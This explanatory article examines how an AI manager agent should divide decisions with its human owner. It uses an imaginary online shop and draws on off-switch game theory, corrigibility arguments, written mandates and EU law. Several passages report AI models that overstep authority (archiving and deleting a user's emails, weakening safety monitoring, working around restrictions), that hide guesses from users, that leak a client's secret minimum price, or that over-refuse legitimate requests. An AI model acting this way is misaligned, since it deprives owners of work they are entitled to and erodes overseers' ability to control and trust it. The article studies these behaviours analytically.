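# When an AI Manager Should Decide, Delegate or Ask Its Human Owner

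## The AI manager, the owner and the decisions between them

An AI manager is an AI agent that plans a piece of work, directs other AI agents as they carry it out, and answers to a human, the owner, for the result. The owner wants the work done and has final authority over it. Having a manager means the owner doesn't need to make every decision, and owners are often busy, asleep or away when one comes up. So the manager has to work out, many times a day, whose decision it is. The decisions that the owner has authorised the manager to make without asking are its *mandate*. Others belong to the owner. Many fall in between, because no one can foresee everything when writing instructions, and these cause most of the difficulty.

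The agents under the manager are called worker agents. For example, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding* (2026) describes how a main agent in OpenAI's coding tool Codex starts a worker, called a "subagent", with a message describing its job. The subagent works on the same files but keeps its own conversation. It reports back when it finishes, and the main agent can then send it more work. In the version studied, Codex did not allow subagents unless the prompt contained a sentence permitting them, so the decision to use workers started with the user.

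People work this way partly to save money. Anthropic recommends using its expensive model Claude Fable 5 mainly as a planner, with the cheaper Sonnet 5 doing the work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports that, by the company's figures, this arrangement achieved 96 percent of Fable 5's solo performance on BrowseComp, a test of web research, at 46 percent of the cost. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable e Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer asked the later Fable 5.2 for a prototype operating system. The model spent eight days coordinating more than a thousand agents that wrote, tested and reviewed the code, too many for any engineer to have approved each choice they made.

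AI managers also exist outside software, at least as experiments. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) recounts how the start-up Andon Labs gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and a San Francisco shop with two human employees to manage. By mid-August Luna had dismissed a worker who came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Stan reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote itself and somebody had to remind it.

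Most people who oversee several agents still do the manager's job themselves. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed how people use Codex, where each task runs in its own thread and the user watches the threads and steps in when an agent needs clarification, review or correction. In the week before 11 June 2026, roughly two thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at once, and most of the others peaked at two. Inside OpenAI, only 10.7 percent of users kept to one at a time, while 28.6 percent had five or more running at some point. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day. OpenAI's staff know the tools well and face no usage limits, so their habits are at best a forecast of how other people will work. Agents are also working for longer without supervision, as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent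 autonomy in practice* (2026) found for its own coding agent, Claude Code. An AI manager is one way to let a person with several agents deal with questions from a single source.

### A shop without its owner for 63 hours

The example from here on is an imaginary online shop whose owner leaves on Friday at 18:00 and returns on Monday at 09:00. An AI manager runs the shop in the meantime, with worker agents for product pages, customer messages and parcel dispatch. Five decisions come up.

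| Decision | What hangs on it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| New wording on a product page | Perhaps a few sales | None |
| A £50 refund outside the shop's policy | £50 and a customer's goodwill | None fixed, but the customer is waiting |
| Which of two delivery firms to use that weekend | The cost and punctuality of the weekend's parcels | Before the parcels leave |
| A 12-month supplier contract worth £24,000 | A year's commitment | The offer ends on Sunday at noon |
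| Deleting inactive customer records to save storage fees | The records themselves, against a small saving | None |

The sums of money are a poor guide to these decisions. The contract involves by far the most money, and its deadline falls 42 hours into the owner's absence, 21 hours before the owner returns. Deleting the records involves hardly any money, but without a backup it may be the only action of the weekend that nobody can undo on Monday. The refund is for a trivial amount, but the owner has already written a policy that excludes refunds of that kind.

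### Four routes for a decision

The manager can change the wording on a product page without asking the owner. The change is presumably within any sensible mandate, and if the owner dislikes the new text, the manager can restore the old version in a minute.

The manager can also delegate, which means giving another party both a decision and the authority to make it. Telling the dispatch agent to book the cheaper delivery firm is only an instruction, but the manager delegates if it tells the agent to choose between the firms on Saturday morning, using its own judgement of their price and punctuality. Safin and Balta (2026) point out in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, a study of how to design agents for regulated settings such as public offices, that a specialised agent given part of a task replaces a human who would have handled it. The system as a whole therefore acts with less human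 involvement, even though the manager does less.

The manager could also consult an *owner proxy* about the refund. This is a model or procedure that predicts what the owner would answer, based on the owner's instructions and past decisions. It has no authority of its own. Suppose the owner has waived the refund policy for regular customers several times this year, and this is a regular customer. The proxy predicts that the owner would say yes, so the manager pays the £50 and adds the refund to a list for Monday. The prediction serves as a *provisional answer*, which the manager acts on until the owner confirms or reverses it. This differs from deciding because the manager claims no authority over such refunds and the matter stays open. Safin and Balta describe a similar arrangement in a public office, where an agent writes a pending case note that a caseworker can amend before submission.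 A refund is harder to undo than a draft. If the owner says no on Monday, the shop may not get its £50 back, so this approach makes sense only because the shop can afford to lose it.

The last option is to escalate, which means asking the owner to decide and holding back every action that depends on the decision. Deleting the records is easy to escalate, since waiting costs one more weekend of storage fees. The contract is harder because the offer will have lapsed by Monday, and an owner who is sent a question on Friday night may not look at a phone until then. The manager therefore also needs to know what to do if nobody answers.

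### Acting without authority, and stalling

An AI manager can make two opposite mistakes. One is a *missed escalation*, in which the agent acts when it should have asked. For example, it may sign the £24,000 supplier contract on Saturday because the terms look good and time is short. Most missed escalations are probably less dramatic. The agent finds a gap in its instructions, fills it with a reasonable guess, and delivers the result without mentioning the guess.

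*What Did the Agent Actually Do* (2026) documents this milder form. Codex was given five research tasks, adapted from problems that others had recorded in automated research. Working normally, it did not disclose the key issues that its user needed to verify. The researchers then added reviews at set moments to check whether the plan had left an important choice open, whether a change of approach needed the user's approval, and whether the evidence supported the conclusions. With these reviews, Codex identified and disclosed the issues. Five tasks built around known problems cannot show how often agents fail to disclose such issues, but the results suggest that Codex could recognise them when prompted to check.

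The opposite error is *needless escalation*, in which the agent asks when it should have acted. If a manager holds new product wording for 63 hours, waiting for approval that the owner never wanted to be asked for, the shop goes a weekend without the benefit of that wording. But an agent can also stall after asking a question it was right to ask. *When Should AI Agents Ask* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two Codex agents working for one person. The agent writing a daily sales report has asked which time zone to use for the start and end of each day. The agent writing a checkout has asked whether a customer may use a coupon on top of a loyalty discount. Both have paused until that person answers.

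Both questions are reasonable, but an agent wastes time if it stops work while it waits for an answer. It can usually organise records or write the code that doesn't depend on the answer. It can also look for the answer itself, in old tests or past orders, and withdraw the question if it finds one. In the shop, Saturday's parcels can still leave the warehouse while a question about the supplier contract is pending.

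Correcting an AI manager that decides too much tends to make it ask too much, and the reverse is also true. An owner who finds that the manager has signed a contract without asking will tighten its mandate, and will then get more questions about product pages. Roughly speaking, the manager should ask when the expected harm from a wrong guess exceeds the harm from interrupting the owner and waiting, but this rule doesn't cover what to do if the owner doesn't answer. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002), Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe criticised earlier systems for offering only two rigid choices, to hand the decision to a person and wait, or to act alone. Either choice can do damage when several agents and people depend on one another. An agent that waits for a user with a broken connection fails in its part of a joint task, but an agent forced to decide for the sake of the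 schedule may decide badly. They had tried the rigid approach in Electric Elves, a system of personal assistants at their own research institute, and reported that it failed dramatically.

### From levels of automation to single decisions

The study of these choices began under water. By the 1970s divers were reaching their limits of depth and safety, and nobody could build a robot able to do one-off jobs on the seabed unaided. The practical course was to let a person on the surface share the work with a computer on a remotely operated vehicle. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how to divide that work, and their report contains the scale for which people still cite it. The original table ran to three pages. In the condensed form that later writers usually print, the ten levels are roughly these:

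1. The person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts, and tells the person only on request.
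9. The computer acts, and tells the person only if it judges that it should.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

This list of design options is still useful, and several of its levels are easy to recognise in current products. But problems arise when a designer picks one level for a whole system. At level 5, the shop's product wording waits until Monday along with everything else. At level 6, a two-hour veto doesn't help an owner who is out of reach for 63 hours. At level 7, the manager signs the contract and deletes the records, and the owner finds out afterwards. No single level suits all five decisions, and the right level for each depends partly on whether the owner can be reached.

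The undersea engineers changed levels during the day. One prototype from that period at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a button that set a mechanical arm to take a nut off a bolt and put it in a box, after which control returned to the operator. Later practitioners, however, tended to treat the levels as a ladder, with full autonomy at the top, and to count each step up as progress.

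Two lines of research went back to choosing who should decide case by case. One was work on mixed-initiative systems, in which either the person or the program can take the lead. According to Wang and colleagues, Eric Horvitz argued in 1999 that a program should weigh up when to act and when to engage the user. The other was adjustable autonomy, a term Scerri and colleagues use for agents that vary their own autonomy as they go, transferring control of a decision to someone else, typically a human user, when the situation calls for it.

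A different objection is that a single scale from human control to computer control implies that more of one means less of the other. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) separates the two, so that a designer can aim for high levels of both automation and human control. Safin and Balta also use two dimensions, but theirs are autonomy, which is how far a system acts without human involvement, and agency, which is what it can perceive and affect. Each has five levels. The autonomy scale runs from the human as operator, who commands every step, to the human as observer, who watches and can intervene, but a system's level can change from one step to the next. They treat whether an action can be undone as part of agency, as a property of the action itself, whoever authorised it. For example, the supplier contract would be just as hard to get out of if the owner signed it.

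Deciding case by case carries a risk that a fixed level avoids. The manager must judge when to stop and ask, and an agent that overrates its own reliability will stop too rarely. Safin and Balta also warn that questions that are too frequent or too vague wear down the user's trust. They therefore retain the *checkpoint*, a pause at a fixed step however confident the agent is, which lets an auditor see in advance where a person will look. The shop's owner could require one before any deletion of customer data and leave the product pages to the manager's judgement.

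## Why an agent should leave some decisions to its owner

A checkpoint stops an agent even if the agent has no reason of its own to stop. But no one can put a checkpoint in front of every decision, so it would help if an agent that cared only about a good outcome for its owner also had a reason to stop. It isn't obvious that it does, because almost any goal seems to give an agent a reason to avoid interference. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

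### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a game between a human and a robot, who can stand for the owner and the AI manager. The robot moves first. It can take an action without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Both players want what is best for the human, but only she knows what the action is worth to her. The robot assigns a probability to each possible value.

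If U is the action's worth to the human, acting at once yields the average of U over the possibilities, written E[U], and switching off yields 0. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the robot can expect E[max(U, 0)]. This is at least as large as E[U] and 0, because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad.

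Suppose the shop's owner answers the phone on Saturday, so the manager can ask about the supplier contract. The manager estimates a 60 percent chance that the contract will gain the owner £3,000 over the year and a 40 percent chance that it will lose £2,000, perhaps because the owner plans to drop that product line. Signing is then worth £1,000 on average, and declining is worth nothing. Asking is worth £1,800 on average, because the owner will sign only if the contract would make money. The extra £800 is the expected loss that the owner's veto prevents, 40 percent of £2,000.

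This advantage shrinks as the manager becomes more certain and can turn negative if the owner makes mistakes. The table repeats the calculation for three levels of confidence, where an owner who makes mistakes makes them equally often with good and bad contracts.

| Manager's confidence that the contract is good | Sign without asking | Ask an owner who never errs | Ask an owner who errs 10% of the time | Error rate above which asking is worse than signing |
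|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | £1,000 | £1,800 | £1,540 | 31% |
| 95% | £2,750 | £2,850 | £2,555 | 3.4% |
| 100% | £3,000 | £3,000 | £2,700 | 0% |

A manager that is unsure of a decision should consult even a fairly careless owner. If it is 95 percent sure, it should consult only a very reliable owner, and if it has no doubts, it gains nothing by asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also modeled a more realistic human, who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is σ² × s − |μ| × c, where s measures how steeply the human's chance of approving rises with the value of the action, and c is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from the information in her choice. The second is what it would lose if something random, such as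 lightning, pressed the switch. In their example, a toddler alone in a self-driving car supplies too little information, and so shouldn't have an off switch within reach. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg and colleagues, 2017) later worked out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and showed that it depends on only five statistics.

In the simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra doubt strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. An overconfident robot, however, is hard to correct, so an owner can rely on this argument only as far as the agent's confidence is accurate.

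The game also assumes that asking has no drawbacks and that the human is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. In the shop, the owner is away until Monday, so an AI manager would have to wait for an answer. The manager also has many other sources of information, such as last year's orders. With another source, the robot in the game might do better to disable the switch, find out for itself and then decide.

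### Obeying an owner who makes mistakes

If owners make mistakes, an agent that understands what its owner actually wants might serve the owner better by ignoring some instructions. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) analysed this in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, using a model in which a human gives an order every round and a robot decides whether to carry it out. The robot doesn't know her preferences at first. One version obeys every order, while the other estimates her preferences from all her orders so far and does whatever best satisfies them.

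If the second robot has an accurate model of how the human thinks, it never does worse on average than the obedient robot, and it does better unless she is perfectly rational. It can do better only by sometimes disobeying. When the human is less rational, her orders are poorer evidence of what she wants, so the gain takes longer to appear, but it is eventually larger.

This case against deference depends heavily on the manager having an accurate model of what the owner wants. Imagine that the shop's owner keeps choosing the more expensive delivery firm because it collects used packaging. A manager that considers only price and punctuality will treat this as a mistake and book the cheaper firm. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model omitted things the human cared about could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. A robot that allowed for too many possible concerns obeyed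 more often and still did better than the blindly obedient one.

They also proposed a way to detect the omission. The robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks whether some set of preferences that its model allows can explain each order on its own. It should nearly always find one, because a single order is easy to explain. If it often fails, its model is probably missing something, and the robot goes on obeying. This improved results when the model had gaps and did little harm when it had none. The human in these simulations is a simple formula, so we can't infer how large the gains would be in a real shop. Still, a manager that can't explain its owner's instructions should probably suspect its own model first.

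### When each side knows something different

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant to the decision. An owner away for the weekend lacks some of that information, and the manager may have read every supplier email since Friday. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each player private information and finds that even a perfectly rational human is sometimes better off with an agent that doesn't ask.

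In their example an agent has code for deleting some files. The code suits either old or new computers, and only the agent knows which. Only the human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

| Human's computer | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
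| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the agent always asks, but can't tell her which code it has. With version 1.0, the average payoff from running the code is −1, so she refuses. With version 2.0, it is +2, so she agrees. The overall average is 1. This rises to 7/4 if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code can do little harm, and she can now infer from being asked that the code is modern.

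If the agent can pass on everything it has observed, always asking becomes optimal again. In this example the average would rise to 2, since she would run the code only when it matched her computer. An AI manager therefore has a reason to send the facts along with the question. If the owner sees "May I sign?" without the terms, the answer may be worth less than the manager's own judgement.

Partial remedies can make the agent ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the agent always asks when the human can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, the best plan has the agent ask less often, and the average result rises from 1 to 4/3. Garber and colleagues found similar reversals when they gave the agent less information or let it send slightly longer messages. How often an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how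 well it serves its owner. Their model still assumes that asking carries no penalty and that the game lasts one step.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Over many steps, a manager can learn from its errors if it can recover from them. Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees assume it can, so they eventually try every kind of action. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example where this fails. In one possible world, the first action earns a reward of 1 each round, and the second traps the agent permanently in a state with no reward. In another, the effects of the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can find out only by risking the trap, so no algorithm can guarantee avoiding it in both worlds.

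Kosoy's solution lets the agent hand some actions to an advisor. Kosoy calls this delegation, although the decision goes up to a supervisor rather than down to a worker. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the world and the advisor's behaviour, and there are finitely many states and actions. In every state, the advisor must avoid any action that destroys long-run value, and must have a probability above some fixed ε of taking an action that is best in the long run. The agent picks a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and follows the best plan for it. Before each step, it checks whether the advisor might take the planned action under every hypothesis it still considers plausible. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never takes actions that destroy long-run value. If not, the advisor acts and the agent learns from watching.

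Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) dropped the finite list in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Their agent meets a new situation each round and may ask a mentor, who shows it what to do. The agent aims to match the mentor's chance of getting through all T rounds without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. They first proved that this is impossible in general if the share of rounds in which the agent asks falls towards zero. In the worst case, the agent becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even with a mentor who never would, because there can always be more kinds of situation than it has asked about, and the small risks from guessing add up.

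The positive result needs two assumptions. First, what the mentor does in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one, with the added risk at most L times the distance between them. Second, the mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Either the class has finite VC dimension d and the situations don't cluster too tightly (σ measures how spread out they are), or it has finite Littlestone dimension d, a stricter condition that allows situations to arrive in any order.

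The agent then asks the mentor in two circumstances. In every round, it has a small fixed chance of asking, however familiar the situation is, so that it keeps learning the mentor's policy. It also asks when a situation is unfamiliar. Before taking an action, it finds the most similar past case in which the mentor chose that action, and it asks if that case is too different. An AI manager working this way would usually pay a refund without asking if it resembled one the owner had approved. It would ask before deleting customer records if the owner had never approved anything similar.

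In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning rewards in a world where actions have lasting effects and nobody resets the agent. They also assume that similar situations lead to similar consequences when the agent copies the mentor's action. The table gives all three guarantees. O(...) means "grows no faster than, up to a constant factor", n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, and D is the largest distance between any two situations the agent meets. Terms in σ drop out under the Littlestone condition.

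| Work | Shortfall | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Average, against the best possible policy: below C·X·H^(−1/4) | More than K with probability at most C·(X·H^(−1/4) + Y·H^(1/4)/K) |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Lost chance of avoiding catastrophe, against the mentor: O((dL/σ)·T^(−1/(2n+1))·log T) | O(T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))·((d/σ)·log T + D^n)) |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Total lost reward, against the mentor: O(L·T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))·(d·log T + 1/σ)) | O(T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))·(d + 1/σ + E[D^n])) |

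In Kosoy's row, C is a constant and H is the effective planning horizon, which is 1/(1 − γ) for an agent that discounts each later step by a factor of γ. The bounds hold when H is long enough. N is the number of hypotheses, A is the number of actions, and t measures how much harm a non-fatal error can do. X is (N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1))^(1/4) and Y is (N⁶ · (ln N)³ · (1/ε + A)³)^(1/4).

In all three cases the agent asks about a shrinking share of its decisions, and its average shortfall per step goes to zero. It can therefore become largely self-sufficient without first making the irreparable mistakes. But the bounds improve very slowly. With a hundred hypotheses, X exceeds 1,000, so (leaving C aside) Kosoy's bound on the shortfall is uninformative until the horizon passes a trillion steps. In the 2025 result, halving the bound on the rate of questions multiplies the number of rounds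 needed by about 16 if one number describes a situation and by about four million if it takes ten numbers, and a supplier contract surely takes more than ten.

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their agent must recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which no existing method can do. The benchmarks also differ. Kosoy's agent can end up better than its advisor, while an agent that only matches its mentor inherits the mentor's faults. These supervisors also always answer at once, which the shop's owner can't do between Friday and Monday.

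### An agent whose values may be wrong

The off-switch game assumes that the agent is on the human's side. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, doesn't make this assumption. It asks Claude to give priority to being "broadly safe", which means not undermining appropriate human efforts to oversee and correct it, even when this conflicts with its own ethical judgement. The argument for this has four cases, depending on whether the model's values are good and whether it accepts correction.

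| | Accepts correction | Resists correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Good values** | Things go well, apart from rare cases in which people wrongly stop it | Things may go well, but nobody could have known beforehand that they would |
| **Bad values** | People can notice the problem and correct it | Nothing stands between the bad values and the harm |

The argument needs these premises:

1. Training is imperfect, so any given model may have harmful values or mistaken views, possibly without being aware of it.
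2. People can't yet verify a model's values well enough to know which row of the table they are in.
3. A model with good values loses little by accepting correction, because safety and ethics hardly ever conflict in its ordinary work.
4. If the values are bad, correction prevents a great deal of harm.

Accepting correction is therefore the better policy for a model that can't prove its values are good. A good agent should be able to see this, and Askell and Carlsmith say a good person in Claude's position would make the same choice. The model has to follow this policy even when it is confident, because a model with bad values could be just as confident.

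The argument depends mostly on premises 3 and 4. If one model in a hundred has bad values, the argument holds only if the harm that correction prevents in that one is more than 99 times the average loss from accepting correction in each of the others. That is easy to believe when correction means stopping, because an agent that stops wrongly has usually lost some time and some useful work. It is much harder to believe when correction means carrying out any order, since a good agent could then do serious harm on command. Askell and Carlsmith ask only for the first kind of correction. Claude may object or decline to take part, but it shouldn't deceive its overseers or resist being stopped.

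They also consider a model that finds evidence of massive fraud by the business it is working for. The model may lack context that would explain the evidence, and it often can't check the facts or consult a colleague. Somebody may have planted the evidence to provoke it. A chain of plausible steps can lead it to a harmful conclusion, and many copies of the model may make the same mistake. So they want it to prefer raising concerns or declining to continue over more drastic action. Ideally, it would raise its concerns before starting, just as a surgeon with doubts should refuse an operation rather than stop halfway through.

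The argument most directly concerns Anthropic's own oversight, which differs from a shopkeeper's authority over an AI manager. But the shopkeeper can't inspect the manager's values either, and so has more reason to want a manager that stops when told to.

### Knowing better and having the right to decide

Most of these arguments are about accuracy. The owner may know something the agent doesn't, or may catch errors the agent can't see in itself. These reasons weaken as the agent improves. In the off-switch game, a robot with no uncertainty left should wait only for a perfectly rational human. Askell and Carlsmith likewise expect to give Claude more latitude as people get better at establishing when to trust it.

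An owner also has a right to decide, whether or not they decide well. Suppose the manager picked the better delivery firm on 95 percent of weekends last year and the owner picked it on 80 percent. The owner now asks for the firm that the manager thinks is worse. The manager should explain why it disagrees and then book that firm, because the owner pays for the parcels and answers to customers when they arrive late. The owner may also simply prefer that firm. If only accuracy mattered, the manager should overrule the owner, as the best-performing robot in the study of obedience would. Askell and Carlsmith come close to recognizing a right to decide when they say they want Claude to treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them".

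If accuracy were the only reason to ask the owner, the manager could instead ask whoever was best informed, perhaps the dispatch agent or a stronger model, or act on a perfect prediction of the owner's answer. But when the owner has the right to decide, the manager needs the owner's authorisation. Correctly predicting that the owner would sign the £24,000 contract doesn't authorise the manager to sign it.

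The owner's right to decide covers only the owner's own affairs, so it doesn't entitle the owner to have the manager defraud customers. The owner also doesn't have to make every decision in person. An owner can tell the manager to choose the delivery firm from now on, and the manager then acts on the owner's authority even when the owner would have chosen differently. But the manager can't treat its own good record as proof that the owner has delegated a decision.

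## Deciding in advance what the manager may decide

To delegate a decision, the owner has to tell the manager before it comes up. A one-page written mandate can do this, but each entry should state what the manager may do, what that applies to, the limit and when the permission ends. The shop's owner might leave this mandate on Friday evening, valid until Monday at 09:00.

| Matter | What the manager may do | Limit |
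|---|---|---|
| Product pages | Change the wording | No changes to prices or guarantees |
| Refunds within the shop's policy | Pay them | None |
| Refunds outside the policy | Pay provisionally if the owner's past decisions point to yes, and list them for Monday | Regular customers only, £60 each, £150 in total |
| Delivery firms | Choose, or let the dispatch agent choose | The two firms already in use, with punctuality ahead of price |
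| Supplier contracts | Negotiate and prepare a final draft | No signature or promise to sign |
| Customer records | List the inactive ones | No deletion |
| The manager's own instructions, permissions and logs | Suggest changes | No changes |

Even where the owner keeps the decision, the manager can prepare for it, such as by getting the supplier contract ready to sign. The mandate also needs a default for anything it doesn't cover. A workable default is to let the manager take small steps that serve a listed task and have it ask about the rest. Having it always ask would be more cautious, but the owner would then get questions about minor details such as font sizes.

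### What owners usually keep for themselves

The owner decides the aims, because the manager has no other standard for judging its choices. The difficult cases are those where two aims conflict. If the owner wants the weekend's parcels delivered cheaply and on time, and neither firm offers both, somebody has to decide which matters more. The owner can do this beforehand by ranking the aims, as the entry on delivery firms does.

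Owners also tend to keep for themselves the decision to make commitments in their name. These commitments last beyond the weekend, and another party may be pressing for them. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models on representing an owner in conversation with someone whose interests differed. In one example, the owner is asking $15,000 for a car, won't accept less than $12,000 and wants to keep that minimum secret. The agent tells the buyer the minimum, then agrees to $11,500 when the buyer threatens to leave.

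Nine of the models failed the owner in at most 19.5 percent of trials. Three failed in at least 53.6 percent, but mostly by refusing the owner's legitimate requests, such as one to summarise the owner's notes. When better instructions or further training reduced one kind of failure, they increased the other. A mandate for negotiations should therefore list what the manager may disclose and offer, as well as what it may not.

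A spending limit of £500 per purchase allows any number of purchases, so the owner needs to set a total too. The owner can enforce the total with, for instance, a payment card that declines purchases beyond it. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) experiment, an AI agent running a small shop in the company's office had no access to a payment interface, so it had to check with a human before buying anything.

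A change of scope is harder to notice, because it can look like extra help. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Emily, who asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some promotions. Emily loses nothing important, but she had asked only for suggestions. Askell and Carlsmith similarly say that Claude should point out other bugs it notices while fixing one, but shouldn't necessarily fix them.

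Lastly, the owner should control the manager's own permissions, instructions and monitoring. A manager that can edit the file containing its mandate could remove any of the other limits. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. That month Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped.

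### Decisions that legally need a person

Some decisions need human review whatever the owner prefers. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them in use, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. High-risk uses include recruiting staff, dismissing them, and assessing whether someone should get credit.

That list includes hiring but none of the shop's five decisions. Fortune (2026) describes a café where Andon Labs' lead agent advertised for a barista, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers, all on its own. A business that did this in the EU would have to plan for Article 14.

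The duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before they were due to start in August 2026. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For systems built into other products, they will start on 2 August 2028, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026).

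Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to face a solely automated decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the business must still let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Refusing a £50 refund is probably too minor for Article 22 to apply, but refusing credit may not be.

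The European Commission proposed changing the article in November 2025. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the new text would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft from the member states had dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. In spring 2026 the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* still listed the package as a proposal, so an owner should follow the existing article unless a new version has passed.

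Where the law requires a person to take part in a decision, an owner who will be out of reach has to name a deputy or let the decision wait. The deputy needs the power to change the outcome and has to review what the manager produces, not just sign it.

### Actual and apparent authority

A mandate sets out what the owner allows the manager to do, but it doesn't always determine what the owner owes other people. Agency law, which governs one person acting for another, distinguishes two kinds of authority. An agent has *actual authority* if the principal's words or conduct give the agent good reason to believe that the principal wants it to act. It has *apparent authority* if the other party reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal, and that belief comes from something the principal said or did.

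Suppose the shop had a human manager, and the owner had told the supplier that this manager "handles all our purchasing". The mandate forbids the manager to sign contracts, so the manager has no actual authority to sign the £24,000 contract. But the supplier has never seen the mandate. If the manager signs anyway, the owner may still have to honour the contract, because the supplier had good reason to think the manager could sign. The supplier would lose this protection if it knew about the limit.

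These rules were made for people. The American Law Institute's definition of agency, which Zhang and colleagues quote, requires both the principal and the agent to consent, and software can't give legal consent. A court may instead treat an AI manager as a tool that the owner used, which would not make it much easier for the owner to escape the contract. In either case, the owner should tell the supplier about the limit. The manager can do this by stating in its first message that only the owner can sign.

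### The delegation envelope and the £50 refund

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, give a formal version of a mandate. They call it a delegation envelope, the set D of actions that someone has authorised in advance:

D = {a : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

An action a belongs to the set only if it passes all four tests. The table applies them to the refund.

| Test | Question about the refund | What to do if the answer is no |
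|---|---|---|
| Meaning, σ | Is it clear that the customer wants money back and not a replacement? | Ask the customer |
| Evidence, ε | Do the current order and payment records support the claim? | Find better records |
| Method, π | Will the money go back by the usual route and appear in the log? | Use the approved route |
| Authority, ι | Does the mandate allow this refund? | Escalate, or don't pay |

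The agent acts when a decision is inside the envelope, asks when it is at the edge, and escalates or abstains when it is outside. Armesto and Kolb illustrate this with an agent that rebooks business trips. It may hold a new fare if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the extra cost is at most $200. It asks about an increase near that cap, and it doesn't act on an international trip without approval.

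The £50 refund passes the fourth test under Friday's mandate because the customer is a regular, £50 is below the £60 limit, and the refund would bring the total the manager has paid out from £80 to £130. The manager therefore has the owner's permission to pay it provisionally. If the mandate covered only refunds within the shop's policy, the refund would fail the test, however deserving the customer was.

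The formula has no borderline cases, because every action is either in the set or out of it. The owner therefore has to decide which cases to treat as borderline. These could be amounts just below the limit, or cases where a word in the mandate is unclear. For example, if a customer has ordered only twice before, the manager might ask whether that customer counts as regular. The answer could put the refund inside the envelope. A £400 refund is well outside the envelope, so the manager would need a new permission to pay it.

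Armesto and Kolb also have a version for agents that aren't sure whether an action passes the four tests. The agent may act if the probability that it passes all four is at least α(R), a threshold that rises or stays the same as the severity R of the action increases. Suppose the manager puts the four probabilities for the refund at 98, 97, 99 and 90 percent, and they are independent. The probability that all four tests hold is then about 85 percent. This would be enough if the owner had set the threshold for small refunds at 80 percent, but not if the action were a supplier contract with a threshold of 99 percent. The 90 percent must be the probability that the mandate allows the refund, not the probability that the owner would approve of it.

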